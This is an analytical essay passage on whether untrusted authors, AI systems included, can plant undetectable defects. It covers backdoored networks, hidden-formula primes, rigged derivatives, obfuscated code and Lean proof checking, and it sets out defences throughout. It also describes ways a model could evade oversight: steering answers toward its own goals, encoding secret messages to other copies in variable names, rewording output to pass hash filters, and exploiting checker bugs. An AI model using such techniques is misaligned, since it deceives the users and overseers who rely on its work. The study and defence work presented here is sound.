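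Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such method can work for every kind of data. If the correct answers have no pattern, asking a model about chosen inputs reveals nothing about any other input, so the user might as well train a new model. This is a serious restriction in practice because people often train large networks for tasks where they know of no simple pattern in the answers.

The obvious remedies are less reliable. The 2022 paper proposed averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input, which works if the user knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs. But an attacker who targets a particular input can corrupt the model's answers on all the inputs around it, and therefore the average. Further training may not help either. The paper proves that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under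 gradient descent, the standard training method.

### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

The defence for decision trees looks at how the model reached its answer. Whether a similar defence could work for more complicated models depends partly on whether their behaviour has an explanation short enough to check. In 2025 Eric Neyman proposed a precise version of this question in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. He started from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, Gowers would expect an explanation.

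The formal conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which map each string of 3n bits to a unique string of the same length. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of the strings, each of the 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros would have about a 1 in 2^n chance of producing such an output. For n = 10, about a million inputs would produce an expected 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of producing none would be around 10^−445. Some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

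The conjecture is that a polynomial-time checking program exists with two features:

- For every circuit with property P, there is an explanation of polynomial length that the program accepts.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, the program accepts no explanation at all.

If the conjecture used 100 percent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that every contradictory logical formula has a short proof that it is contradictory. Most researchers doubt that claim. The 99 percent version doesn't require proofs, because the program may accept some circuits that lack the property.

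The arguments for the conjecture are mostly intuitive. Neyman reports that when the Center experimented with small circuits built to have property P, the reason they had it was obvious at a glance. Hilton, a co-author of the defendability paper, says the Center would have to abandon the conjecture if random reversible circuits often had property P, because the property would then be no coincidence. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that a slightly weakened version, together with a further plausible assumption, implies much stronger versions. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose replacing random circuits with wide random neural networks, which are closer to real models. They prove that the outputs of these networks are nearly independent exactly when the function applied at each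 unit is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs.

If the conjecture is true, every circuit that avoids some output against enormous odds has an explanation for doing so, and a user could ask for it. That would support the Center's plan to explain why a trained network performs so well and then flag inputs on which the network works differently from usual, as it might on a trigger. But even then, there may be no efficient way to find the explanation, so an honest trainer might be unable to supply it. The guarantee against wrongly accepting a circuit also covers only random circuits, so the checking program might accept a circuit that someone deliberately built to avoid the forbidden output on every input except one.

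If the conjecture is false, some circuits behave in astronomically unlikely ways for no reason that a given efficient program could check. A user who insisted on explanations would then have to reject some circuits that do exactly what their makers claim. This wouldn't necessarily give attackers a way to build such circuits, because, as Neyman notes, someone could disprove the conjecture without finding one. The Alignment Research Center says a disproof might change its research direction. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the team has since turned to a related conjecture, that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the model's internal structure can do at least as well.

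### From networks to arguments

A defect of this kind is much harder to hide in a written argument than in a neural network. Nobody expects to understand each of a network's weights, and random-looking numbers are normal among them but would stand out in written reasoning. The backdoor theorems therefore apply to a model's reasoning mainly when the reasoning relies on a large object, such as a trained classifier.

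The theorems also require that the author of the argument influenced how the object was made. A model that answers a question did not choose its own starting weights or the random numbers used in its training, so the theorems don't show that it could plant a backdoor in itself. Training could still produce harmful behaviour that appears only in rare situations, without anyone planting it. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for this, but warn that the analogy is imperfect because no random draw picks the trigger when such behaviour arises through training. Developers, however, can examine the whole training process. In the obfuscation theorem, a defender who could see the secret the attacker used to build the circuit would easily spot the trigger.

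*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that, in a common kind of attack, an attacker who can influence only the training data can't use cryptography to hide a trigger rule. The attacker picks a secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers, and the rule reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples. If the training procedure can learn the rule from those labels, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it.

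Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy, but neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a problem related to learning with errors. The theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, so it doesn't guarantee that a defender will notice the backdoor or obtain labelled examples of triggers. It also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers, edit the weights directly or tailor the training inputs to the secret.

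An AI system that trains another model for a user may control all of these. To remove its control over the random numbers, the user can supply them or have several independent parties generate them together, and then require a proof that the system ran the agreed training algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only if the user knows which algorithm to ask for, and a user may have turned to the AI system because they lack that knowledge.

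## Number theory, finance and software: where defects can be built in

A company that asks an AI system for a 1,024-bit prime number to use in encryption will accept almost any of the about 10^305 that exist. If some of them have a hidden weakness, the system can supply a weak one and still do what the company asked.

Premise 3, that ordinary tasks leave room for undetectable flaws, is most plausible when the author can choose among many equally acceptable objects that look random even when nobody has tampered with them. Unlike a request for the factors of 8,051, a request for a prime, a pool of loans or a long program allows this choice.

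### Choosing among good answers

Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, study exploitable search, in which a model uses this freedom over many requests to favour answers that also serve a goal of its own. In their example, a model advises researchers on which experiments to run. Each piece of advice is sound, but the model systematically fails to mention problems the researchers have overlooked. A commenter objected that this is underperformance, since reviewers who could recognise the missing point would give a higher score to an answer that included it. The commenter thinks the central danger is an answer that already scores near the maximum and also contains something harmful, such as a security hole.

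A model can also use arbitrary choices to send messages. If a program has 300 variables and each could have either of two equally good names, the choice of names can encode 300 bits, which is enough to store an encryption key for another copy of the model to read later.

The general remedy is to take the choice of answer away from the model, ideally by drawing one at random from all the equally good answers. If one in a million of these had a security hole, the user would get a flawed answer about once in a million requests. But nobody can list all the good versions of a long program to draw from.

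An idea that takes less effort uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. The user could accept only answers whose hash begins with 20 zeros, which is true of about one in a million. UK AISI points out that a model could reword its preferred answer until the hash fits. Twenty phrases with two possible wordings each give about a million versions. Requiring enough zeros would stop this, but a long program may contain thousands of free choices. The user would then have to require thousands of zeros, and even an honest model could not find an acceptable answer.

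Pfau and Irving propose a game between two models. The first model secretly picks a test that labels some answers as bad, and the second model then submits an answer. The first model wins if its test flags that answer and it can produce a similarly good answer that passes. The second model is easy to beat if it always favours one kind of answer, so its best strategy is to spread its answers evenly over the good ones. If every harmful answer has a harmless one close to it with a similar score, at least half of the answers submitted under this strategy will be harmless.

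That is a weak guarantee, and the proof assumes unlimited computing power. A commenter also argued that the first model could invert a test for harm so that it flags harmless answers, which might push a well-behaved model into doing harm half the time. The reply was that harmful answers should be rare among the high-scoring ones, so spreading the answers evenly would seldom produce one. Whether that holds depends on the task. Nobody has a reliable way to remove the free choices from a long piece of writing or code, though removing them is much easier when a short public rule can generate the whole object.

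### Primes with a hidden formula

Diffie-Hellman is a method that lets two people agree on a secret key over a public line. It uses a prime that everyone may know, and it is secure because working out an exponent from a remainder is hard. For example, dividing 2^69 by 101 leaves a remainder of 3, but someone who knows only 2, 101 and 3 has to search for the exponent 69. Finding the exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem, and for a large prime, trial and error would take far too long.

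The best method for large primes is a version of the number field sieve, which people also use for factoring. It collects numbers that have only small prime factors. If the prime comes from a formula with small coefficients, the sieve can work with smaller numbers. These are more likely to have only small prime factors, so the search is much faster.

Anyone who knows such a formula can keep it secret. For example, 3a² + ab − b² gives the prime 937 when a = 17 and b = 10, and nothing about 937 reveals where it came from. In *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016) did the same with a degree-six formula that had seven secret coefficients of up to 11 bits, and they replaced 17 and 10 with two secret 51-digit numbers. The result was a 1,024-bit prime that looked random and met the usual recommendations for digital signatures. Producing it took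 12 core-hours, the equivalent of one processor core running for 12 hours.

Fried and colleagues then used the formula to solve discrete logarithms for their prime. The main computation took about 400 core-years, or a little over two months on academic computers, after which they could find an individual exponent in 80 minutes. Another team had needed about 5,000 core-years for an ordinary prime of only 768 bits, although part of that difference came from the type of prime.

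Someone who guesses the secret formula can quickly confirm it, but there are slightly more than 2^80 formulas of this size to try. A general method that ignores the formula would break keys based on this prime in about 2^80 steps, each requiring less computation than testing a formula. Searching for the formula is therefore more work than breaking the encryption without it. Fried and colleagues tried to find a faster way to detect the formula and failed. The evidence that detection is hard is weaker than for planted clique, because there have been fewer attempts and no reduction from a well-studied problem supports it.

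Cryptographers had considered such primes in 1992, and most experts on a conference panel thought the weakness would be difficult to hide. They were discussing 512-bit primes, for which the formula had to come from a set small enough to search. The conclusion stayed in reference books after people moved to larger primes, where it was no longer true.

One weak prime could expose many users. A 2015 survey found that 37 percent of the million most popular websites supported the same 1,024-bit prime, which a widely used server program included without any record of how its developers had chosen it. Fried and colleagues searched more than two million primes in use for carelessly hidden formulas and found only a few primes whose special form was already obvious. Their search could not have found a formula as well hidden as their own.

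### Publishing the seed

An honest author can easily rule out a hidden formula. They choose a starting value, called a seed, and use a standard procedure based on a hash function to turn it into a prime. If they publish the seed, anyone can repeat the procedure and get the same prime. Someone who built the prime from a secret formula would have to run the hash function backwards to find a matching seed. The US standard for digital signatures includes this procedure but makes publishing the seed optional, and Fried and colleagues found that few people publish one.

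A dishonest author could try many seeds and keep one that gives a weak prime. Whether this is practical depends on how common the weakness is. Only about one 1,024-bit prime in 2^600 comes from a formula of the size that Fried and colleagues used, so nobody could find one by trying seeds. If some other weakness affected one prime in a million, about a million seeds would be enough. Some internet standards limit this choice by deriving their primes from the digits of π or e.

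The checker can therefore demand a safer form for shared primes, so premise 4 fails there. That changes when the honest author also needs a secret. An RSA key, for example, is the product of two secret primes, and publishing the seeds would reveal them.

Using a larger prime helps too, but less than its length suggests. Fried and colleagues estimate that exploiting a hidden formula in a 2,048-bit prime would take about 6.4 billion core-years. That was out of reach in 2016, but it is only about as much work as attacking an ordinary 1,340-bit prime.

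### Bad loans in a few derivatives

A financial derivative is a contract whose payments depend on other assets. One common kind, the collateralized debt obligation or CDO, pools many loans and divides the income from them into layers called tranches. The senior tranche gets paid first, and the junior tranche gets whatever is left.

A shorter 2011 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* uses a pool of 100 mortgages to explain the appeal of tranches. Each mortgage pays $1 million unless the borrower defaults, and the senior tranche receives the first $80 million. If 10 percent of the borrowers default on average, the senior tranche almost always receives its full amount. If the true rate is 15 percent, the pool loses another $5 million on average, but the senior tranche loses only about $150,000. A buyer of the senior tranche therefore has little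 to fear from a seller who knows more about the mortgages.

That reasoning applies to one pool. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) studies a bank that sells many derivatives at once and knows which classes of loan are bad. The bank can't remove the bad loans, but it can choose which derivatives to put them in.

Suppose the bank sells 1,000 derivatives based on 1,000 classes of loan, the same size as the example in *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. Each derivative contains one loan from each of 100 classes and pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 of those loans default. Fifty of the 1,000 classes are bad. As in the model of Arora and colleagues, loans from bad classes always default, and loans from good classes default half the time.

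If the bank mixes the loans at random, a typical derivative has five bad loans, and about five of the 1,000 derivatives fail to pay. If the bank instead puts 40 bad loans into each of 100 derivatives and spreads the rest thinly over the other 900, about 88 of the 100 fail, along with about one of the 900. The same loans then produce about 89 failures instead of five.

The trick works because the number of defaults in a derivative normally stays close to its average. With 100 good loans, the standard deviation is five defaults. Including 40 bad loans adds 20 defaults on average, which is enough to push most of the rigged derivatives over the limit. To rig a derivative with D loans, the bank needs only a few times √D bad ones.

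A buyer could easily catch this bank, because two rigged derivatives have about 36 classes in common, while two ordinary ones have about ten. In a much larger market, the bank could use so many bad classes that two rigged derivatives would seldom share more than usual. The buyer would then have to find a group of derivatives and a group of classes with unusually many links between them, which is the planted dense subgraph problem.

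### How large the market has to be

CITP's post describes the buyer's problem as NP-complete, which would only mean that its worst instances are hard. Boaz Barak, a co-author of the paper, explained in the comments that the paper makes the stronger assumption that the problem is hard on the random instances that arise in this market.

Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting High Log-Densities*, show roughly where detection becomes difficult. In a random network of a million points with about 1,000 links each, each member of a group of 1,000 points would have about one link to the rest of the group by chance. The paper's methods can detect a denser group of that size hidden in the network if each member has somewhat more than 32 such links. With 20 links each, the group is still far denser than chance would make it, but the researchers knew of no polynomial-time method that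 would detect it.

Arora and colleagues suggest one set of sizes that they believe current algorithms cannot handle. For N classes of loan, there are N^0.8 derivatives with N^0.3 loans each, and N^0.7 of the derivatives are rigged. Up to 2N^0.8 classes are bad, and each rigged derivative contains 6√D bad loans. Taken literally, these figures require more than three billion classes before the bank has enough bad loans to fill its rigged derivatives. With 4√D bad loans each, as in the example above, it would still need about a million. The theorem describes a market that grows without limit, so it is poor evidence that a bank could hide such a scheme among a thousand derivatives. Barak acknowledged that the paper did not study real derivatives in detail, but he expected the complications of a real market to make the buyer's task harder.

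Real sellers may be able to hide defects just by withholding information, without relying on a hard problem. According to the 2011 article, US regulators alleged that Goldman Sachs selected particularly bad mortgages for a derivative with the help of an investor who was betting against the housing market. The buyers, who did not know how the mortgages had been selected, lost almost $1 billion.

### What the suspicion costs

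Undetectable rigging also hurts honest sellers, because buyers can't tell them apart from dishonest ones. In an example from Arora and colleagues, a seller's loans are worth 90 to buyers but only 81 to the seller, who would rather have cash. The seller would gain 9 by selling everything at full value. The table shows how much of that gain the seller loses because buyers are unsure what they are getting.

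| What the seller offers | Gain lost, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| The loans themselves | 6.23 |
| Derivatives that buyers can check for rigging | 2.34 |
| Derivatives that buyers cannot check | 8.54 |

For the seller, derivatives that buyers can check are much better than selling the loans directly, but derivatives that buyers can't check are worse. Both results depend on what buyers are assumed to believe. Buyers who can check are assumed to value the derivatives between 75 and 76, and those who can't, between 60 and 80. The figures therefore illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate losses in any actual market.

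In some versions of the model, buyers could not prove that the seller had rigged the derivatives even after losing money on them.

### Derivatives whose evenness can be certified

*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2019) describes a scheme that removes most of the seller's choice. A public rule fixes which numbered places belong to which derivatives. The seller decides only which loan goes in each place, and buyers can easily check that the seller followed the rule.

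The pattern is an expander graph, a network in which any small group of points has links to many different neighbours. Suppose each loan appears in 100 derivatives and 50 of the loans are bad, which makes 5,000 links between bad loans and derivatives. If the pattern guarantees that any 50 loans reach at least 4,750 different derivatives, the remaining 250 links can give at most 250 of those derivatives more than one bad loan. At least 4,500 derivatives therefore contain exactly one, wherever the seller puts the bad loans.

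Because two different placements of the bad loans look so similar, they also give the tranches similar values. Zuckerman proves that in this example, moving the bad loans can change the total value of all the senior tranches by at most 500 times the difference in value between a good loan and a bad one. Without the pattern, the limit would be 5,000 times. The proof holds even if the loans depend on shared conditions such as the housing market, and even if bad loans are worth something. But it shows only that the seller can't gain much from where the bad loans are placed, so the buyer still has to worry about how many there are.

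Zuckerman also explains why shuffling the loans with a hash of the current time isn't enough. The seller could try different times, or number the loans differently, and keep the most profitable result. This danger is greater than with the seeds for primes, because a prime with a hidden formula is too rare to find by luck, while a seller of derivatives profits from even a slightly uneven arrangement. The best of 1,000 random arrangements will typically be more than three standard deviations better for the seller than the average one. Using the digits of π instead would prevent the seller from trying again, but nobody has proved that they give an even arrangement.

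The certified patterns are seriously limited in practice because the bad loans must occupy fewer places in total than there are derivatives. This rules out the earlier example, where they occupied 5,000 places in 1,000 derivatives. Most random patterns would spread the loans very well, but it seems hard to certify that any particular one does. The patterns that Zuckerman can certify are weaker. With a trillion loans, a trillion derivatives and each loan in 10,000 of them, one setting of the theorem covers at most 17 bad loans and only halves the seller's potential gain.

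At realistic sizes, buyers would probably do better with a random draw carried out jointly with the seller, as one commenter on CITP's post suggested. They would have to accept a small chance of an uneven result, but the seller could not keep redrawing until the result was profitable.

### Why no checker can understand every program

Writing software allows more freedom than choosing primes or constructing derivatives, and no short public rule can write the program in the programmer's place. There is also no general procedure for finding out what a program does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

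The same limit applies to questions about safety. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete the user's files. To find out whether a harmless program stops, someone could add a final instruction to delete the files and run the checker on the result. The modified program would delete the files only if the original program stops, so the checker would solve Turing's problem. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this argument to every question about a program's behaviour that has different answers for different programs.

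These theorems concern checkers that have to handle every possible program, so they limit real checkers less than they seem to. A real checker can reject any program it can't analyze and require a simpler one. It can also limit the input size and running time, which makes every such question answerable in principle, but testing every input can still take too long. A program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take 585 years.

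### What program obfuscation promises

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand how. Ideally, someone with the rewritten program would learn only what they could by running it on inputs of their choice. In 2001 Barak and other cryptographers proved that no method can achieve this for every program. The earlier result on backdoors uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker kind that hides only which of two equivalent programs was rewritten.

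A program with a hidden defect doesn't always give the same outputs as a sound one, so it isn't obvious that this weaker promise helps to conceal defects. The connection comes from pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient checker can distinguish from random. Consider three programs:

1. The first is sound.
2. The second misbehaves if the generator turns its input into a particular 256-bit string. That string is truly random, and the generator accepts only 128-bit inputs, so almost certainly no input produces it. The second program therefore behaves exactly like the first, and after obfuscation no efficient checker can tell them apart.
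3. The third is the same as the second, except that its author made the 256-bit string by running the generator on a secret input. The program misbehaves on that input. But a checker who could tell the second program from the third could also tell the generator's output from a random string.

Therefore, no efficient checker can distinguish the obfuscated sound program from the obfuscated defective one. The argument holds only if the obfuscator and the generator are secure and the sound program is also obfuscated. A user who accepts only readable code would reject both programs. Some honest authors have reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting a trade secret, but a model writing software for a user seldom does.

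### Narrowing the room in ordinary software

Users can take some choices away from the author of readable code. An automatic formatter sets the spacing by a fixed rule, so the author can't use spacing to carry a message. Another program can rename the variables. Users can also have several independent parties compile the code and check that the results are identical, which makes it harder for any one of them to slip something in. Like the published seed, this check works because anyone can repeat it.

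None of this shows that the code does the right thing. Testing helps when a defect affects many inputs. If a program passes a million random tests, its user can be about 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than three inputs in a million. But those tests would almost certainly miss a defect that appears only when the input is one particular 64-bit number.

A specification, which states what the program must do, removes more of the author's freedom, but it has to be complete. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Also requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input closes that gap. A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification then covers every input, including those no test would reach. The proof doesn't cover behaviour that the specification leaves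 out, such as running times that reveal a secret.

Most software has neither a complete specification nor a proof, so its users depend on people and programs that check the code for mistakes. AI systems have become much better at this. In a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, as well as 18 that were already there.

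Reading code can reveal flaws that testing misses. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without exposing the flaw.

A single reading is still unreliable, but repeated readings are more likely to find a flaw. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan described asking OpenAI's o3 model 100 times to look for a known flaw in part of the Linux kernel. The model found it eight times and reported false problems 28 times. At that rate, 100 attempts would almost certainly find the flaw, but someone would have to sort through the false reports. When Heelan gave the model more of the surrounding code, it found the flaw only once in 100 attempts,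 but it also found another that he had not known about.

The old flaws were apparently honest mistakes, and the organisers of the DARPA contest planted theirs to test the contestants. A flaw whose author was trying to get past an AI audit is harder to find than either kind. The author could run the same audit in advance and discard every version it caught, just as a dishonest seller could keep reshuffling loans. But the author can't run future models, which is a reason to repeat the audit as models improve.

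## Formal proof and repeated measurement: where errors are hard to hide

A program checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic, so an author can't hide a flaw in an unchecked step, as they could in ordinary software wherever the tests and reviewers fail to look. Many mathematicians check proofs with Lean, a system that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every Lean proof has to pass a small trusted component called the kernel. Even if the tools that people and AI models use to write a proof are faulty or malicious, a working kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow.

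### Checking 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. The release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, without a paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code is 17 million lines long, and a person spending 30 seconds on each line would need 16 years without a break to read it.

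Every step of the proof has to be right, so it is as sensitive to a single error (as high in ρ) as an argument can be. Someone who checked only a sample of the steps would learn very little, but a computer can check them all. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued the next day, certifies that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file, a plain record of the proof without the code that generated it. Several checking programs then read that file. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a newer one, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64.

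The computation needed to check a proof grows roughly in line with the proof's length. Lean's shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, has 2.5 million lines, and con-leche checks it in about 100 seconds on eight threads, as de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). The Riemann proof has about seven times as many lines and took at most 16 times as much processor time to check, on a different machine.

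The match isn't exact, because a single line can require the checker to do a long calculation. A third checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on such calculations in five of the proof's 175,187 files, and all five passed when Sutherland raised the limit. A checker that runs out of steps doesn't accept the proof, so an author gains nothing by making a false step slow to check.

Computational hardness doesn't help the author hide an error either. Suppose the author has planted a clique of 200 vertices in a graph of a million and wants to prove that the graph has no such clique. The claim is false, so it has no valid proof, and a working kernel will reject any attempt without looking for the clique.

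### Proofs that only people have read

Readers of an ordinary proof skip steps that look routine, and errors in those steps can survive for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood published a map on which one of the steps fails. The theorem itself turned out to be true.

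A later case resembles an obfuscated argument, although nobody intended to hide the error. Around 1990 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about the algebraic description of shapes. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the theorem was false, but he could not say where their proof went wrong, so it was unclear which side had made the mistake. Voevodsky believed the theorem until 2013. By then he was a leading advocate of proof assistants, programs that check each step of a proof and would have rejected the faulty one.

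Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most authors. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. This makes Premise 4, that the checker can't demand a form that is easier to check, much weaker for mathematics.

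### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof can pass the kernel and still establish something other than what its readers think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, forgetting that Lean counts zero as one of them. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

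That mistake does little harm, since nobody can prove the false version. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved a version of a problem by Paul Erdős within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out an assumption, which made the problem follow from a known result. Nobody had noticed this before Aristotle solved it. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether the result was a big deal, and Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm the formal statement.

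A formal proof can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one of these papers, OpenAI announced a proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it covered the proof of the conjecture.

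Careful people also make mistakes when they write formal statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes a project whose members translated 50 theorems from a leading journal by hand and reviewed the results. AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven more cases, the translation was fine but the journal article had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The maintainers of FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections by 2 October 2026.

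Definitions are the hardest part to check, because a one-line theorem can depend on thousands of lines of them. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem's statement means. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the list's most irregular entries. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

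That evidence counts only against faulty definitions that leave a group off the list, since the theorem would then be false and have no proof. If a definition let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would still be true and might be easier to prove, so an author who wanted to plant an error would choose that kind.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, treat specification as one of the fatal weaknesses of automated proof and warn that a flood of AI-written manuscripts will exhaust reviewers' attention. The objection is strongest when new definitions are long. At 30 seconds a line, reading the 5,600 lines would take 47 hours, which a few specialists could manage for one important theorem but not for hundreds. The Riemann proof required little reading because its statement is one line that was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools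 confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that line.

The proof itself may also change in translation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, even harder than deciding whether programs stop. Like Turing's theorem, this concerns a method that must handle every possible text, so it doesn't prevent a person from comparing one statement with its translation. They also argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't match the written proof released with it. The Lean proof still establishes its own formal statement, but someone who borrows a step from the written version can't count on Lean having checked it.

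### Extra axioms and faulty checkers

Lean lets authors add axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof, so an author could assume the conclusion. This is easy to catch, because one command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Sutherland found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A bug in the kernel is more serious, because anyone who can get it to accept one contradiction can then prove any statement. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. It passed both the kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the two programs had unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to examine one part of a certain kind of definition. nanoda did examine that part, but the old copy had a different bug that happened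 to let through what the proof contained there. lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel, because its author had adapted that part of the kernel's design.

After Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a few essentials and reported the bug, the Lean team had a fix ready within an hour. Users found other faults that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that could be exploited only if the author's own code was running in the same process as the kernel. Checking an export file avoids that risk. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed a nonsensical few-line proof that Lean marked as correct because of a bug outside the kernel's logic.

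Running a second checker is the usual precaution, but experts disagree about its value. After the Collatz episode, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had helped find several more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes were found in a deliberate search for bugs, so Paulson may still be right about proofs offered in earnest, but they show that a second checker can stop an attack on the first.

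Using several checkers protects better against accidents than against a determined author. If three unrelated checkers each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a thousand, all three will accept only one in a billion. But an author who searches for bugs needs just one usable bug in each checker, so the total work is only the sum of the work for each checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that, with a bug like the one in July, a single proof can exploit flaws in two checkers at once.

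The Lean team therefore set out to prove a checker correct. Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that its method can never accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that the version of set theory it uses is consistent. The official kernel checked the proof, so the argument is slightly circular. Faults could also remain in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program, so the team produced a second version in another programming language, which relies on different software. An author would now need a bug that gets past both versions.

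Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug unless somebody asked it to. If one did, the flaw in its proof would stay hidden only until someone repaired the checker and reran the stored proof. Size is a more immediate limit on checking. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and de Moura says that current methods for external checkers won't handle the billion-line libraries that people now propose.

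### When an error has to be large or widespread

Experimental science relies on repeated measurement. A proof checker's kernel can't check a laboratory result, because no fixed rule determines what an instrument should have shown. But when several studies measure the same thing, one false result has little effect on the overall conclusion, as in a majority vote.

Suppose 25 laboratories measure the same quantity, each with a random error of about one unit, and a checker takes the average. Chance moves the average by about 0.2 units. An author who wants to shift it by one unit has to add 25 units in total, and can put them all in one result or spread them out. The last column of the table adds up the squared differences between each result and the average. If the laboratories were honest, this total would be about 24, give or take 7.

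| Results falsified | Change to each | Expected total of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 units | 624 |
| 5 | 5 units | 124 |
| 12 | 2.1 units | 51 |
| 20 | 1.25 units | 30 |
| 25 | 1 unit | 24 |

A few large falsehoods are obvious from the numbers alone, so to avoid notice the author has to falsify about 20 of the 25 results. A checker who picks one laboratory at random and repeats its measurement precisely enough then has an 80 percent chance of exposing a false result. This doesn't depend on an unproved assumption about hard problems. In many fields, though, honest results differ by more than their stated errors because the laboratories use different methods or study different people, which makes false results harder to detect.

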